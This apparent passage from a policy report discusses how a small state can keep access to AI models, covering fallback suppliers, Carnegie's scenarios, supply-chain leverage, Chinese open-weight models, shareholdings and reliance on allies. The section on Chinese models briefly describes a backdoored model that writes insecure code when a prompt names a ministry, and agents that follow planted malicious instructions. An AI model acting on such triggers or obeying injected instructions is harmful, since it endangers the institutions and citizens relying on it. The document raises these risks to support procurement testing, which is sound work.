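Vendors' courses can be good, but evaluators who have learned only from one developer will tend to look for the problems that developer looks for. The state should pay its evaluators' salaries and send them to at least one course that no developer funds. Consulting more institutes helps only if they have their own evidence, because three institutes that rely on the same system card still give the state only one source.

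A second supplier helps only if it uses a different model, not the same one under another name. Adding American suppliers also doesn't protect a state if the US government bars foreigners from all of them. Suppose each American supplier has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year for its own reasons, and the government has a 3% chance of imposing such a ban. With one supplier, the state has about an 8% chance of losing its only model. A second supplier reduces the chance of having none to 3.2%, but a third reduces it only to 3.0%, because nearly all the remaining risk is of a government ban.

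An open-weight model addresses that risk. The €125,000 figure is based on the state buying a €350,000 server and spreading the cost over five years. One server could easily handle the assistant's 270 or so questions a day, though perhaps not every other service as well. If three states shared the server and its electricity, each would pay about €69,000, including its own staff time. Renting space from an American cloud company would be cheaper, but the company might have to obey the same order. The state also has to test the fallback in the national language beforehand, or it will spend the first weeks of an emergency doing so.

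Leicht suggests that European allies could jointly keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a fallback. He thinks its models would be weaker than the best ones and warns governments not to force their ministries and companies to use them in normal times. That advice suits a small state, which could not support a national developer but could easily keep a copy of another developer's model.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

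How much of this protection a state needs depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, which Winter-Levy (2026) wrote with two co-authors at Carnegie, sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones.

Fast progress and a large gap lead to what the article calls Chokepoint World. In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because it has learned to block distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips. Models become far better than Mythos at cyberattacks and military tasks, so American security agencies push to restrict them, and allies lobby for special access. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this in the restrictions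 of June 2026.

The other scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The table below applies all four scenarios to the example state, placing these three according to what their names suggest.

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World: the fallback keeps services running but is too weak for cyber defence, so the state needs an ally's warnings | Transform or Die: good models are easy to get, but dangerous abilities spread quickly and tests go out of date |
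| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access: vetted access is worth a long negotiation, because the terms will stay useful | Adopt for Advantage: the state can buy from whoever is cheapest and concentrate on testing products |

Winter-Levy cautions that the world may move from one scenario to another and that the variables are linked, since a race for more computing power may bring both fast progress and a large lead. Researchers disagree about the gap. Leicht expects it to grow as developers just behind the frontier run short of money and chips. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how the technology spreads.

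A small state does not need to settle this argument, because it can test the best closed model and the best open-weight one on its own benefits questions every six months. If the closed model misleads 5% of callers and the open one 6%, the gap hardly matters for that service, however large it is in cyberattack capability. The grid operator may reach a quite different answer, so both scenarios may apply in the same state at once.

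### Leverage for a state that has none

Winter-Levy's firmest advice is to find a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, meaning something the United States needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. He argues that this is valuable in almost every scenario. *The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, repeats a list of possible chokepoints that Judith Dada gave in *The Economist* after the June shutdown. The list includes chip-making machines in the Netherlands, advanced memory in South Korea, semiconductor equipment in Japan, industrial data in Germany, and energy in Canada and Norway. Of these countries, only Norway has fewer than ten million people.

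This is poor advice for a state of 1.3 million people with no such industry. Taiwan, the article's example of success, began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, so a new chokepoint could take decades to build. Leicht concedes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that many poorer countries have no strategically vital assets to bargain with. The same is true of many rich but tiny countries.

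Electricity might give a country some leverage over a vendor. In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes that countries offer American companies cheap power for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke its promise, the country could cut the power and make the data centre useless. If the US government ordered the company to break it, companies with data centres under such deals would lobby against the order.

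Most small states generate too little electricity to gain much bargaining power by hosting data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, more than all of Estonia. A centre a tenth of that size would still take about a tenth of Estonia's supply, and a company with several gigawatts elsewhere could do without it. Iceland could bargain from a stronger position because it generates more than twice as much electricity as Estonia uses, despite having fewer people.

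Small states could instead join a coalition led by countries that control chokepoints. But guywj warns that the United States could get members to leave one by one, and a member with nothing to withhold would have little say over the terms. A small state should still ask to join early, because a large coalition may value its vote in international bodies.

The remaining option is expertise. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that because nobody can fully see inside an AI model, influence shifts towards those who run trusted audits and certification. A country that neither the United States nor China distrusts can offer these to both. Tran's examples are Singapore, South Korea and India, but Singapore drew on years of investment and many specialists. The example state could pursue a narrower goal, such as developing the best available tests for fraud against digital identity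 systems or for safeguards in a group of related languages. This might persuade a company to engage with it, but would hardly have changed the June directive.

### Chinese open-weight models

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the strong open-weight models that Britain's AI Security Institute compared with closed ones, are both Chinese. A state that wants a strong fallback will therefore have to consider Chinese models. They are free to download, and unlike any closed American model, a copy already running on the state's own computers cannot be withdrawn by Washington or Beijing.

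The security risks of a Chinese model depend on how the state uses it. The developer's app or online service sends people's questions to the developer's computers, where the Chinese government may be able to obtain them. A copy downloaded to an isolated computer sends no data out, but it could contain hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a particular ministry. A test of 200 questions would probably miss this. An American or European model could also contain hidden behaviour, so the state has to judge which governments have a motive to plant it.

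Ordinary weaknesses may matter more. In September 2025 NIST's AI centre reported that agents based on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This weakness would be dangerous in an agent that can change benefit records, but much less so in a translation tool. The finding is more than a year old, and the centre promotes American interests, so the state should run a similar test on the current model before relying on the result.

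Leicht also questions whether Chinese companies would keep releasing their best models once other countries depended on them, and thinks they already seem to be retreating from open release. If they stopped, the state's copy would keep working but fall further behind every month. The server probably also contains American-designed chips, so the state would still need an ally's permission to replace it.

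According to Leicht, the US administration wants American open models to take market share from Chinese ones. A government that asks Washington for early warnings may also find that US officials object to its ministries using Chinese models. It is hard to estimate how much this would matter, but they would presumably object more strongly to Chinese models in the defence ministry than in a public library.

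The state should decide whether to use Chinese models function by function, because a complete ban would remove a cheap fallback and unrestricted use would carry real risks. A Chinese model on an isolated computer could be good value for court translation or as a spare for the note-taker, where a person checks every result. It is a poor choice for the electricity grid, or for an agent with access to personal records. The state should also test open-weight models from Google and Mistral on the same questions, and choose one of them if it performs nearly as well.

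### Does owning part of a developer help?

A rich small state can also buy a stake in a frontier AI company. Forethought, a research organisation, lists such investment among the ways that states might secure access. Singapore offers the best test. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February, at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC, 2026). GIC had also invested in the previous round.

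GIC and other investors together paid $30 billion for just under 8% of the company. The announcement mentions no board seat, special voting rights or access to models. The June directive still affected Singapore even though it owned shares, and its agreement with Anthropic eight months after the investment did not include priority access to unreleased models.

GIC may also have gained less visible influence. When Anthropic went public in November, GIC said their partnership went beyond financial backing (Chong, 2026, *‘IPO and beyond’*). Anthropic has also opened an office in Singapore, but heavy use of its products there would explain that even without GIC's influence.

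Other small states could not afford even this much. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) values Anthropic at just below $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares the next day, which is less than 0.06% of the company at that valuation. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, which surely gives it more influence than the shares do.

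A state that owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest when it evaluates that developer's models. Suppose its fund holds $5 billion of the shares and its evaluators find a flaw that would cut the share price by 10%. Publishing the finding would cost the fund $500 million, at least ten times what Singapore's Digital Trust Centre has to spend over five years. There is no public evidence that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has tried to influence the country's evaluators. But other governments that rely on the evaluators' findings about Anthropic cannot easily rule out such influence, which makes the findings less useful.

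A state whose public fund owns shares in an AI company it evaluates should publish the size of the stake, forbid the evaluators and the fund from discussing unpublished results with each other, and bar the evaluators from owning shares. A foreign institute could also check a sample of the state's tests of that company's models. More countries may soon need such rules because, now that Anthropic is listed, any public pension fund that invests across the American stock market is likely to own some of it.

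### The case for relying on an ally

Many small states already rely on an ally for their defence, and could reasonably do the same for AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four routes for middle powers: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing sovereignty with other states, and spreading purchases across suppliers from different countries. Alignment is quick and stable, and Chatham House thinks it suits countries with limited technical capacity, which describes the example state better than Canada.

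The June cut-off also gives this argument some support, because it was brief and left older models available. The state could instead spend €400,000 a year on hiring two or three people to test the products its citizens use every day. An ally's institute will also judge dangerous capabilities better than a team of five could.

The counterargument is that even a well-meaning ally can put itself first. The June directive shut out allies too, and a small state has no vote in Washington. Replying to Leicht in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that tying European industry to American developers will only deepen its dependence. Europe, however, has more alternatives than Estonia would have alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* accepts partnerships with the superpowers but urges states to pool whatever needs scale and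 keep control of how they apply AI.

A small state can use the audit to help decide which services need a fallback. If the ally's withdrawal would stop court translation for 15 days and the courts can wait for 30, the dependence is acceptable and money for a fallback is better spent elsewhere. If the benefits office can manage for only a week during a similar outage, it needs a fallback, however much the government trusts its ally. The state will have to accept an ally's help with dangerous-capability tests, but it should keep its own tests, logs and contracts at home so that it can still disagree with the ally.

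### Leicht's criticism

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that AI safety advocates have given middle powers the wrong job, since these countries cannot steer how American and Chinese companies develop AI. Foreign rules work only if companies would rather comply than lose the market. When a rule becomes costly, Leicht expects a developer to ask the US government for help, and few governments want a dispute with Washington. Such rules were easier to pass when officials could negotiate them quietly, but AI is now too prominent for that.

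He adds that trying uses up scarce specialists, annoys the US government, and makes safety advocates look as if they put a global mission above their own country's interests. He would rather they worked on defences against misuse, the economic effects of AI, and how to use it well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

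Schwab and colleagues tested part of this criticism against the rules of twenty jurisdictions. They found that most binding duties fall on the organisations that buy or use AI, so governments are already mostly doing what Leicht recommends. They also argue that states can close some gaps at home, such as in incident reporting, without waiting for an international agreement. But a study of legal texts cannot show that Leicht is wrong about influence.

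Events since January suggest he was somewhat too pessimistic. The EU AI Office has begun to use its powers, but has not yet forced a developer to do anything expensive. Singapore's request for faster incident warnings helped win a loose promise from Anthropic, at very little cost.

Leicht is mostly right about a country of one million. A team of two should not spend months on a treaty to control American companies. But his distinction between developing AI and using it is less clear for an evaluator, because the grid operator cannot prepare for an attack without knowing what the newest models can do. His remedies, such as trading data centres for access, also require assets that most small states lack. Backing a joint call for faster incident warnings takes an official a day or two, which is a sensible amount of time to spend on influencing developers while the team tests the benefits assistant.
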